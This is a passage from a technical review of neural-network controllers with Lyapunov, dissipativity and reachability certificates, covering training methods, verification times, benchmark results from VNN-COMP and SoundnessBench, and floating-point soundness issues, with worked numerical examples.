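| Path following, wide steering limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s | 30 |
| Path following, narrow steering limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s | 39 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s | – |

The paper summarises these results as a speedup of 40 to 10,000 times, although the smallest speedup in the table is 30 times. α,β-CROWN ran on an Nvidia 5090 GPU, while dReal usually runs on a CPU, so part of the speedup may come from the hardware.

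In the last row, going from two variables to four multiplied even the faster verifier's time by about 20,000. If two more variables multiplied it by the same factor, a proof would take almost 50 years. This is a crude extrapolation from one system, but it makes the unfinished proofs for six variables unsurprising. In discrete time, CT-BaB's network for the pole on a cart took 68 seconds to prove from scratch, but its region is much smaller.

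For the planar drone, α,β-CROWN proved only that a trajectory starting with V ≤ 0.2 never leaves that set, and the proof took about 58 hours. The verifier had to check only the thin shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. V decreases throughout this shell, so no trajectory can cross it outward. The proof does not show that the drone settles at its target from inside the set, or that trajectories from outside ever enter it. The learned region extends to V = 0.89, and the only evidence for most of it comes from the PGD search and the simulations.

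The conference version reports 104,614 seconds for a thicker shell, from 0.2 to 0.21. A thicker shell contains more states, so the shorter time must come from some other change. That version cites Clip and Verify, the method for trimming boxes, which may partly explain the difference.

The unproved hole around the target is also harder to measure in six dimensions. For the planar drone, Li and colleagues list its volume as 0 because none of 50 million samples fell into it. The final box has a volume of about 4.2 billion, so if the samples were drawn uniformly from it, each represents a volume of about 85. A hole with a volume of 250 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing no sample. Such a hole would be tiny compared with the learned region, but more than four times the volume of CT-BaB's entire certified region for this drone.

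### Converging trajectories and failed conditions

The largest system is a drone that moves in three dimensions and has twelve state variables. Li and colleagues write that no earlier method produced a region for it. However, Dai and colleagues trained a controller for such a drone in 2021, with a proof for a neural network model of its dynamics.

The first stage produced a working controller in every run, but the second did not remove all the violations. Even after long refinement, a PGD search with more steps and restarts often found counterexamples. According to the code page, Verified-Intelligence released the models for this drone without the refinement. Yet more than a million simulated trajectories from the learned region all converged.

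These results don't contradict each other, because PGD tests V and the simulations test the controller. In the system

ẋ = −x + 4y,  ẏ = −y,

y decays to zero and x follows, so every trajectory converges. Take V = x² + y². At the point (1, 1), V̇ = 2 · 3 − 2 · 1 = 4, so V rises, and PGD would correctly report a counterexample. Along the trajectory from this point, V climbs from 2 to about 3.8 before it falls to zero. The function x² + 5y² has no such problem. Its rate of change is −2(x − 2y)² − 2y², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The counterexample therefore refutes the first V and not the stability of the system.

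A violation can also mark a real failure, such as a second resting point where V̇ is zero. Starting simulations at the states that PGD returns would help tell the two cases apart, because the claim is known to be weak at those states and random starts may never come near them.

A million successful simulations could also miss a fairly wide set of failing states. If the starts were independent and uniform, the simulations show with 95 per cent confidence that at most about three starts in a million fail. In twelve dimensions, a copy of the region shrunk to 35 per cent of its width in every direction contains only about 3.4 millionths of the volume. If every trajectory from a set that size failed, a million random starts would still have about a 3 per cent chance of missing it. The simulations are good evidence that the controller works from typical states in the region, but much weaker evidence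 that it works from all of them.

### Success rates over five runs

Li and colleagues ran each method five times on each system, with different random seeds. The table compares their two-stage method with Wu and colleagues' 2023 method, Yang and colleagues' 2024 method, and CT-BaB. The region sizes are averages, and the older region is the largest average among the three earlier methods.

| System | 2023 method | 2024 method | CT-BaB | Two-stage method | Older region | Two-stage region | Ratio |
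|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | – | 80% | 80% | 100% | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 |
| Double integrator | – | 60% | 60% | 100% | 130 | 303 | 2.3 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | – | 60% | 40% | 100% | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 |
| Path following, wide limit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 24.1 | 122 | 5.1 |
| Path following, narrow limit | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 |
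| Pole on a cart | 100% | – | 20% | 100% | 0.93 | 306 | 330 |
| Planar drone, PVTOL model | – | – | 80% | 100% (PGD only) | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 |
| Planar drone | – | 100% | 80% | 100% (PGD only) | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 149,000 |
| Ducted fan | – | – | – | 100% (PGD only) | none | 43,100 | – |
| Drone in three dimensions | – | – | – | 100% (simulation only) | none | 1.2 billion | – |

A dash marks a system that the older method did not cover and that Li and colleagues could not easily add. Their conference slides show 0 per cent instead of a dash for the 2024 method on the pole on a cart and for the 2023 method on the planar drone. These zeros may stand for runs that never took place, so they are poor evidence that either method fails on those systems. The slides also show a success rate of 80 per cent for the 2024 method, but according to the preprint's table, that figure is for the Van der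 Pol oscillator. On path following, the 2024 method succeeded in every run.

Five runs on a single system are too few to distinguish an 80 per cent success rate from 100 per cent, because a method that succeeds 80 per cent of the time still has a one in three chance of succeeding five times in a row. The difference is clearer across the seven cases with completed proofs, where the two-stage method succeeded in 35 of 35 runs and CT-BaB in 22 of 35. However, Li and colleagues tested an early version of CT-BaB. The earlier methods also had no published settings for the oscillator and the double integrator, so their results on those systems depend on how well Li and colleagues tuned them.

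### Regions 150,000 times larger

In the abstract, Li and colleagues report regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, but three of the ratios in the table are below 5. The largest ratio is for the planar drone, where CT-BaB's region has been proved and the two-stage region has only passed PGD. Where both regions have been proved, the gain is 2.3 to 6 times for systems with two variables and 330 times for the pole on a cart. The 330 figure is based on the only run in which CT-BaB succeeded. The final version of CT-BaB gives a region of 1.35, which reduces the gain to about 230 times.

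Much of the difference on the planar drone comes from the size of the box in which CT-BaB trained. The box had a fixed volume of 2,714, and CT-BaB's region could not extend beyond it. The two-stage region is about 2,400 times larger than the box, and CT-BaB's region filled only about 1/61 of it. Multiplying the two factors gives the ratio of 149,000, which makes the two-stage region about 7.3 times as wide in each of the six dimensions.

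Letting the box grow is useful because designers rarely know in advance how large the region can be. But part of the added volume has limited practical value. In one run, the drone's final box includes tilts of up to 12 radians, almost two turns in either direction, so the same physical orientation appears in it several times. The pendulum's box extends to 30 radians. The drone's box also includes tilt rates of up to 88.8 radians per second, or 14 turns per second.

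At such speeds, the difference between continuous and discrete time also matters. The two-stage controller adjusts its output continuously, while a digital controller holds its output fixed between updates. With updates every 0.05 seconds, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, a drone spinning at 88.8 radians per second would turn about 250 degrees between updates. So even a completed continuous-time proof would not show that a digital version of the controller works from those states.

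## Adding disturbances, uncertain parameters and safety limits

In the proofs so far, the current state determines the next one. This is no longer true if there are gusts of wind or if a motor weakens as it heats up. The search for counterexamples and the proof then have to cover every allowed disturbance or parameter value as well as every state.

### A region can be too small

In the system x⁺ = 0.5x + d, the disturbance d is at most 0.1 in either direction. A constant disturbance of 0.1 can hold the state at 0.2, so we can't prove that the state always converges to 0. We can still prove that the state stays between −r and r if it starts there and r is at least 0.2, because the size of the next state is at most 0.5r + 0.1, which is then no more than r.

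With disturbances, lowering the threshold ρ can invalidate a proof, which never happens without them. For example, the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 fails because a push of 0.1 moves the state from 0.1 to 0.15, outside the interval.

In their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues give a general condition for regions of this kind:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(d),  with ψ(d) ≤ ν for every allowed disturbance.

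If V(x) ≤ ρ, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which is at most ρ when ρ ≥ ν/κ. The next state must also stay in the box. In the example, V = x², κ = 0.5 and ψ(d) = 2d² meet the condition. This gives ν = 0.02 and ρ ≥ 0.04, so r must be at least 0.2, the same limit as before. The verifier checks the condition over a joint box of states and disturbances.

### Dissipativity and the storage function

A proof that the state stays in a region does not show how strongly it reacts to small disturbances. *Dissipativity* covers this too. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), train a controller together with a *storage function* V, which generalises the Lyapunov function and behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target, never negative, and can rise only as fast as a *supply rate* s allows:

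V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ s(d, e),

where e is the quantity that the controller should keep small. One common choice is s = γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖². Adding up the inequality over a whole trajectory then gives

Σ‖e‖² ≤ V(x₀) + γ² Σ‖d‖²,

so γ limits how much the system amplifies disturbances. For the system x⁺ = 0.5x + d with e = x, the choices V = 2x² and γ = 2 work, because

V(x⁺) − V(x) − (4d² − x²) = −½(x − 2d)²,

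which is never positive. It is zero at x = 2d, where a constant push d holds the state, so no smaller γ is possible.

The supply rate can be positive, so V may rise, and the inequality alone does not keep the state in the region. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore also require that if V(x) ≤ ρ, then V(x⁺) ≤ ρ for every allowed disturbance.

The test system is the pendulum with the weaker motor, which is just strong enough to hold the pole still at every angle. The first experiment adds an outside torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. When this torque constantly pushes the pole away from upright at its maximum strength, the motor can hold the pole still only within about 67 degrees of upright.

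In the second experiment, the torque that reaches the pole can differ from the commanded torque u by up to 25 per cent. This unknown error is modelled as 0.25wu, where w is one more bounded variable, which can take any value from −1 to 1 and change at every step. At its weakest, the motor can hold the pole still only within about 50 degrees of upright. The supply rate is zero here, so V must not rise for any allowed w.

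### Searching over states and disturbances together

The controller stores two numbers and updates them at every step. The closed loop therefore has four state variables, and the search includes d or w as a fifth coordinate. PGD starts from random points in the joint box and moves all five coordinates at once towards the worst violation of either condition. Training uses the worst points found so far and fresh random samples. As in the 2024 method, a further loss term penalises high values of V at candidate states. Here, the candidates are 1,024 states around the edge of the initial region.

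Once PGD has found no violation for several epochs in a row, the program uses simulations to enlarge the box, as in Zubov training, up to a maximum growth factor. Training ends when the box stops growing. (The printed algorithm applies the test for violations to the random samples, which would be a weaker test than the one the text describes.)

Several clean epochs, in which the search finds no violation, are only limited evidence that none exists. If a single search misses a violation with probability 0.9, ten independent searches all miss it with probability 0.35. This method uses the clean-epoch rule only to decide when to enlarge the box or stop training. It then finds the final region by bisecting over ρ, and α,β-CROWN must prove both that the state stays in the region and that the supply inequality holds.

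### Proved areas for the pendulum

The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and speed. The linear method is a baseline that replaces the sine and the torque limit with quadratic bounds.

| Experiment | Linear method | α,β-CROWN before training | V trained | V and controller trained | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | 0.16 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 6 min | 26 min |
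| Uncertain motor | 0.80 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 19 min | 96 min |

Junnarkar and colleagues emphasise that the first region is 78 times larger than the baseline's. Most of this gain comes from the verifier, which certified 51 times the baseline's area for the same controller and V. Training increased the area by a further 52 per cent.

The disturbance experiment also compares gradient search with proof. Before training, PGD and the verifier accepted the same area, 8.2. After training, PGD found no violations in an area of 13.1, and the verifier proved 12.5. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to looser bounds on the more complicated V. This is plausible, but the unproved 5 per cent could also contain violations that PGD did not find.

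The guarantee on amplification is weak because γ is 100. Under it, a constant disturbance at its limit of 0.075 newton metres could produce a long-run root-mean-square value of up to 7.5 for angle and speed combined. The condition that keeps the state in the region probably restricts the pendulum's motion more than this guarantee does.

Two details limit what the areas mean. First, an angle and speed count as certified if the four-variable region contains them together with some value of the controller's memory. The guarantee therefore applies only if the memory starts at such a value, and zero may not be one. Second, the program finds the box for the proof by sampling states with V ≤ ρ and adding a small margin. If sampling misses a corner of the region, the verifier never checks it. In the disturbance experiment, V is always at least half of its quadratic part xᵀPx, so the ellipsoid xᵀPx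 ≤ 2ρ contains the whole region. A box around this ellipsoid would always be large enough, but it would make the proof slower.

### A parameter that changes over time

The controller in these experiments has no measurement of the disturbance. Sometimes a controller can measure what changes, such as the mass of a rocket that burns fuel. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function that both take such a parameter p as an input (NPV stands for "nonlinear parameter-varying"). It assumes that p and its rate of change stay within known limits.

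The rate matters because V now changes even when the state does not:

V̇ = ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, p) + ∂V/∂p · ṗ.

For example, let ẋ = −x and V = px². Then V̇ = (ṗ − 2p)x², so V falls only while ṗ is less than 2p. If p can be as low as 0.2, this V works only if ṗ stays below 0.4.

V̇ is linear in ṗ, so its largest value always occurs at a combination in which each rate is at its minimum or maximum. There are two such combinations for one parameter and eight for three. The program checks each one instead of searching over the rates.

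The *robust region of attraction* contains the starting states that converge for every allowed history of the parameter. Niloy and colleagues estimate it by the set of states where V(x, p) ≤ ρ for all p. Training begins with a controller that imitates LQR controllers computed at different parameter values, and then has two stages:

1. PGD searches over states and parameter values in the whole region of interest, and training lowers the violations it finds. This continues until fewer than 1 per cent of the search results violate the condition and the set of stored counterexamples stops growing.
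2. The search concentrates on the estimated region, and a second loss term lowers V at random states to make the region larger. Training stops when violations are again below 1 per cent and the region no longer grows.

In the first test, a pendulum's motor delivers between 20 and 100 per cent of the commanded torque, and this share changes by at most 10 percentage points per second. The second test uses a drone with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Wind pushes the drone with up to 2 newtons along each axis, and each force changes by at most 0.5 newtons per second. The controller receives the exact wind forces, which in practice would require an estimator.

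### Counterexamples in the finished region

For both systems, about 1 per cent of a million PGD results still violated the condition by more than a tolerance of 0.001. With roughly 10,000 counterexamples, neither region is even a candidate region for the stated condition. The condition requires V to fall at a minimum rate, so V may still fall at some of these states, but too slowly.

A million simulated trajectories from each estimated region, and another million from each whole region of interest, all reached the target. This is good evidence that the controllers work. But Niloy and colleagues describe only one parameter history for each system, and the robust region has to account for every possible history. The drone test was still demanding in one respect, because the wind changed up to 7.5 times faster than the limit assumed in training.

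Even with no violations left, the proof would be incomplete, because a state can leave the estimated region while V falls. Suppose the parameter has two possible values, with V₁ = x² + 4y² and V₂ = 4x² + y², and ρ = 4. At (0.9, 0.8), V₁ is 3.37 and V₂ is 3.88, both below ρ, so the point is in the region. If the parameter stays at its first value while the state moves to (1.5, 0.3), V₁ falls to 2.61, as required, but V₂ rises to 9.09, so the state has left the region. The second stage of training no longer searches for violations outside the region.

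Niloy and colleagues did not attempt a formal proof, explaining that existing verifiers do not directly support a region defined by the maximum of V over all parameter values p. Their program estimates this maximum from ten parameter values for the pendulum and 27 for the drone (three along each wind axis). They argue that this is enough because V cannot change arbitrarily fast with p, but they give no limit on how fast it changes.

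A different condition avoids both problems: for every pair of state and parameter, either V falls at every extreme rate or V(x, p) ≥ ρ. This is the "or" condition of Yang, Dai and colleagues with extra inputs, which verifiers can check. If V is also at least ρ on the sides of the state box, then V stays below ρ at the current parameter value along every trajectory that starts in the estimated region, so V keeps falling. For the drone, however, the verifier would have to cover nine variables in continuous time, and Li, Zhong and colleagues could not complete such proofs for six variables.

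### Staying safe without settling

A proof of convergence does not guarantee safety. A controller that balances a pole on a cart may still run the cart into the end of its track along the way. A system can also stay safe without converging. For example, x⁺ = −x stays in the interval from −1 to 1 if it starts there, but it never settles unless it starts at 0.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove safety alone. Their journal article appeared in July 2025, and the AAAI conference published a reprint of the abstract in March 2026. They describe the safe states by h(x) ≤ 0, where h might be the distance by which a cart has passed the end of its track. The *value function* of a controller is the largest h that the trajectory ever reaches:

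V(x) = max( h(x), h(x⁺), h(x⁺⁺), … ).

States with V(x) ≤ 0 stay safe forever. A network can only approximate V, so a proof has to establish two conditions for every x with V(x) ≤ 0:

h(x) ≤ 0  and  V(x⁺) ≤ 0.

The first condition ensures that the current state is safe, and the second ensures that the next state is also in the region. By induction, the whole trajectory is safe.

V may rise and fall inside the region as long as it stays at or below zero. No quantity has to approach zero at a target, so the proof does not need to exclude the states around it. The difficult states are at the edge of the region. For continuous time, Li and colleagues describe a *barrier function*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. It may fall no faster than a rate proportional to its value, so it never becomes negative.

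Training starts from an equation that gives extra weight to the present:

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max( h(x), V(x⁺) ),  with γ = 0.9.

This version is easier to learn, but its region is too large. If h(x) = −1 and V(x⁺) = 0.1, the formula gives V(x) = −0.01, so the state counts as safe even though a later state violates the limit. The rest of training has to remove these states by alternating between gradient search and a mixed-integer solver, which runs only when the search has found nothing for a while. The controllers are fixed. Eight are linear with limits on their output, and the ninth is a neural network trained beforehand.

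### Boundary-guided backtracking

The search looks for a state inside the region whose successor x⁺ lies outside it. It starts inside and moves in the direction that increases V(x⁺) fastest. If a search step leaves the region, ordinary backtracking shortens it until it stays inside. When the time step is short, V(x⁺) and V(x) have similar gradients, so near the edge the search direction points almost straight out of the region and the shortened steps make little progress.

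*Boundary-guided backtracking* also turns the step towards the edge each time it shortens it. Let g be the search direction and n the outward direction in which V grows fastest, both with length 1. The method computes a direction at right angles to g that leads back into the region,

b = (g · n)g − n, rescaled to length 1,

and after s reductions moves along 0.5ˢg + (1 − 0.5ˢ)b, with a step 0.8ˢ times as long as the first.

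Suppose the region is the lower half of a plane, the trial state is 0.01 below the edge, and g is about (0.1, 0.995). With a first step of 0.1, ordinary backtracking at the same rate takes 11 reductions to move the state 0.0009 along the edge. Boundary-guided backtracking takes three reductions and moves it 0.045, about 50 times as far.

Training is also faster with the new method. For a pole on a cart, training took 4,590 seconds with ordinary backtracking and 83 seconds with the new method. For a robot arm with six state variables, training with ordinary backtracking reached its limit of 100,000 iterations, while the new method finished in 854 seconds.

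### Networks with fewer pieces

Yang, Hu and colleagues found that the solver's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of linear pieces in the ReLU networks. They therefore add a little noise to each state during training and penalise every neuron that switches on or off as a result, so neighbouring states tend to share a piece. This reduced the number of pieces about fivefold in the networks that model the dynamics and about fourfold in the value functions.

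For a drone with four state variables, training without any such penalty ran past the two-hour limit. With the penalty, the final proof took 2.9 seconds. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, gave faster proofs than this penalty on three of the nine tasks, but somewhat reduced accuracy and region size.

To keep the region from shrinking as training removes counterexamples, the program looks for safe states that are just outside the region but have a successor inside it. Adding such a state to a valid region keeps the region valid, so training can lower V there without conflicting with the proof. For the pole on a cart, this raised the share of safe states that the region covers from 1 to 40 per cent.

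### Nine proofs and 21 failed checks

The solver verified the final region for all nine tasks in the Cersyve-9 benchmark. Training times in the table include every failed check. The last column estimates how many of the controller's safe states the region contains. A state counts as safe if a 100-step simulation from it never violated the limit.

| Task | State variables | Training time | Solver checks | Final proof | Safe states included |
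|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 1 | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 175 s | 1 | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 4 | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Drone | 4 | 55 s | 1 | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 83 s | 1 | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 322 s | 4 | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 2 | 311.9 s | 87% |
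| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 40% |

Every solver check before the last one failed. In four of the nine tasks, the solver therefore found violations after the gradient search had stopped finding any. This happened 21 times in total, including 14 times for the robot arm. (A few of these could be false alarms at the very edge of the region, where the solver also rejects V(x⁺) = 0.) Without the solver, training would have ended with an invalid region in these four tasks. The gradient search used only 1,000 trial states and ten steps per round, so a heavier search might have caught more violations. But it suited its problem better than plain PGD, because every trial state stayed inside the region.

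The second condition, as printed, does not require x⁺ to stay in the box. The pendulum's safety limit applies only to its angle, so a trajectory could in principle exceed the box's speed bound and enter unchecked states.

The proofs also cover only the modelled dynamics, without disturbances. Yang, Hu and colleagues sketch a robust version, in which the solver chooses a bounded disturbance together with the state, but they leave the experiments to future work.

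A proved region of this kind can protect a system whose main controller has no guarantee. A *safety filter* lets that controller act as long as the next state stays in the region, and otherwise switches to the controller used in the proof. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) trains such filters without a model of the system and verifies them on four benchmarks. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error of a learned value function. Shifting the threshold by this bound gives two sets, one guaranteed to lie inside the true set and the other to contain it, so the designer can see how much of the true set the proof might leave out. The paper demonstrates this only on a double integrator.

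### The cost of an added variable

In gradient search, a disturbance adds one component to each gradient, which takes little extra computation. The bigger problem, as with an extra state variable, is that the search is less likely to start at a point from which it can reach a counterexample. But often the worst disturbance is the largest one, and then this problem nearly disappears. For example, in the system x⁺ = 0.5x + d, a search that starts at x = 0.8 moves d to its maximum of 0.1 from any starting value, because V(x⁺) increases with d over the whole range.

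Verification time depends on how the added variable enters the equations. The verifier doesn't need to split the range of a rate such as ṗ, because V̇ is linear in it, but three rates still turn one condition into eight, one for each combination of their extreme values. In Junnarkar and colleagues' first experiment, the disturbance is added to the torque, while in the second, the uncertainty multiplies it. Both experiments have five variables, but verifying the trained controller took 26 minutes in the first and 96 in the second. Looser bounds on products may explain part of the difference, although the two storage functions also differ in size.

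The nine safety tasks show a similar pattern. The robot arm has the most state variables and needed the most solver checks, but its final proof took only 5.5 seconds. The pole on a cart has two fewer variables, but its proof took 31 times as long. The cart's motion is nonlinear, unlike the arm's, so the network that models the cart adds many more pieces for the solver to examine.

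## What a completed proof can still miss

The PVTOL coding error and the missing equilibrium input in the 2019 code were both mistakes in the statement given to a solver. A verifier can also get the answer wrong when the statement is right, because it has a bug or because its arithmetic differs from the controller's. Even a correct proof covers only a model of the machine, so its conclusion may not hold for the machine itself.

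### The Lyapunov benchmark

Developers of verifiers compare their programs in VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a Lyapunov benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team contributed. The benchmark uses a controller and a function V trained with CT-BaB for a planar drone with six state variables. The team replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so verifiers don't have to bound sines or products. The whole calculation has only 275 parameters. In each of the 80 problems, a verifier has less than half a minute to determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds at every state in a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

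α,β-CROWN and a newcomer, Vibecheck, each solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Two other tools, NNV and PyRAT, found nine and eight counterexamples but proved nothing. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University had an AI system, Claude Code, write the program over two months. Its agreement with α,β-CROWN is useful evidence because the two programs were developed separately, although both use the same kind of straight-line bounds.

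Agate, which proved none of the rings, was the only tool penalized on this benchmark. Its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug. No tool was found to have produced a false proof, but the benchmark is not a demanding test for false proofs. NNV starts by sampling for counterexamples, and since it proved no ring, it probably found its nine counterexamples that way. Most of the false statements were therefore easy to refute. The rings also exclude the states next to the target, where proofs are hardest.

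*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scoring rules for the previous year. For that competition, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip and Verify, the box-trimming method, and reported that it can cut running time on Lyapunov problems by more than half.

### How the organisers detect a false proof

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. If every wrong answer were detected, guessing "proved" instead of timing out would raise a tool's expected score only when the guess had more than a 93.75 per cent chance of being correct.

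But the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A false "proved" therefore earns 10 points unless another tool finds a counterexample. Let q be the probability that the answer is false and r the probability that someone then exposes it. The expected score is

10 − 160qr.

If other tools expose one false proof in four, guessing pays whenever the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

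For example, the VNN-COMP 2026 entrant SobolBox samples a network's inputs, improves the most promising samples by local search, and answers "proved" if the outputs it has computed rule out a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Most of them were probably right, but SobolBox had not proved any of them. The competition still counted 204 of them as correct and gave the tool full marks on two benchmarks. It penalised SobolBox twice, both times on a benchmark where other tools found two more counterexamples than SobolBox did.

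The results for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, are harder to interpret. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems for which PGD finds counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2023, another tool, Marabou, also reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and according to Zhou and colleagues, these later turned out to be unsound. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the scoring cannot confirm this.

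The organisers of the 2026 competition tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the problem's limits by a small tolerance. A property could therefore hold under the original limits but fail under the relaxed ones, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Inputs now have to meet the limits exactly. If a counterexample's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used to penalise another tool's proof.

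### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench, the set of classifiers with deliberately hidden violations, addresses this weakness because its designers know that some of the properties are false. For each of the 26 networks, Zhou and colleagues chose ten problems with a planted counterexample and ten without, so a developer cannot assume that every property is false. They placed each planted counterexample near the edge of the allowed input box.

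In tests on four small configurations, no planted counterexample stayed hidden when training used only the latest PGD results. When training also used the results of the previous 300 rounds, between 6 and 10 out of 10 stayed hidden.

The benchmark keeps 206 of 260 planted counterexamples, the ones that 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each and a collection of other attacks did not find. These include 31 of the 40 planted in networks with only ten inputs, so a violation can be hard to find even when the input is small. However, these networks have around two million weights or more, while the drone controllers have layers of eight neurons and much less room for a narrow defect.

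The benchmark exposed bugs in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs of the same ten false properties. The cause was auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both, which treated average-pooling layers as if their windows never overlapped and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The developers have fixed this. The controllers in this field have no such layers, so the bug did not affect their proofs, but it shows that two verifiers can give the same wrong result because they share faulty code. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported proofs for 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

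A verifier that passes SoundnessBench can still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues added a bug to two verifiers that made them discard a random share of the boxes during branch and bound. On the networks they tried, no false proof appeared until the share reached about 38 per cent, so a verifier that discarded a third of the boxes would have passed.

The 2026 competition used a newer version with two larger networks and 60 problems:

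| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then computes bounds once, without splitting. At least 45 of the properties are false, and its PGD search refuted none of them. A training loop that stopped whenever such a search found no counterexample would have accepted all 45. α,β-CROWN did much better, but its team also designed the benchmark.

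The penalties may be for false proofs or invalid counterexamples, since the published totals do not separate the two. The organisers did not score tools against the planted answers, but say they will explore doing so in future competitions.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a processor stores each number with limited precision. In single precision, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1, because the processor cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly and rounds it to 2²⁴. If it subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1, the result is 1.

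Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's results. They found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier and built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong answers.

One remedy is *outward rounding*, which means the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact value always lies between them. This keeps the proof correct for real numbers, but not necessarily for the program that runs. In the example, a verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1 without rounding, so its interval contains only 1. A controller that adds from left to right gets 0, which is outside that interval.

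In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built hidden switches into a digit classifier by adding neurons that detect the numerical precision or the order of additions. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested, including the β-CROWN method on which α,β-CROWN builds, missed at least two of the four kinds of switch. They conclude that a proof about the running program has to account for its exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations. This is feasible on a processor that always calculates in the same order, but much harder on a GPU, where the order can vary from run to run.

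These switches need enormous weights and an attacker who puts them there. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary classifiers, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. At the usual perturbation sizes, a PGD search found no false certificates. They appeared only for perturbations of about 0.000002 or less. Murray then added a million to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and cancelled the effect in the next layer. Accuracy hardly changed, but at least 24 of 9,549 certificates were now false.

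Murray's remedy is to keep the proof about real numbers and add a guaranteed limit on how far rounding can move the outputs. The same approach suits a control loop, because the processor computes only the controller's output while the machine runs, not V or the pendulum's motion. Rounding therefore acts like a small disturbance in the torque. If it changes the torque by at most 0.00001 newton metres, it changes the speed of a 1 kg, 1 m pendulum by at most 0.0000005 radians per second in each 0.05-second step. The earlier inequality for disturbances then covers the error, and the state settles very close to the target instead of exactly at it.

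Rounding can also disturb the usual fix for the equilibrium input, which subtracts the network's output at the target, N(0), from its output N(x). If the designer computes N(0) on a GPU and stores it, while a small processor on the machine computes N(x), the two values may differ slightly at the target. Computing both on the same processor, with the operations in the same order, avoids this.

A more direct method is to verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. Without added models of the mathematical library, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous error of accepting false properties, which it did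 ten times.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, and a proof can be made easier to check if the verifier saves its final boxes and the lines it used as bounds. A much smaller program could then confirm, in exact arithmetic, that the boxes cover the region and that the bound holds on each box. This program would not need the verifier's method for choosing the cuts or the slopes.

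For the three-neuron controller verified by hand, such a record has two entries. The violation is at most 0.1x − 0.4 on the box from 0.5 to 2, and at most −x + 1.8 on the box from 2 to 3.5. The checker confirms that both lines are valid bounds, then evaluates each at the ends of its box. The largest value is −0.2 on both boxes, which completes the check.

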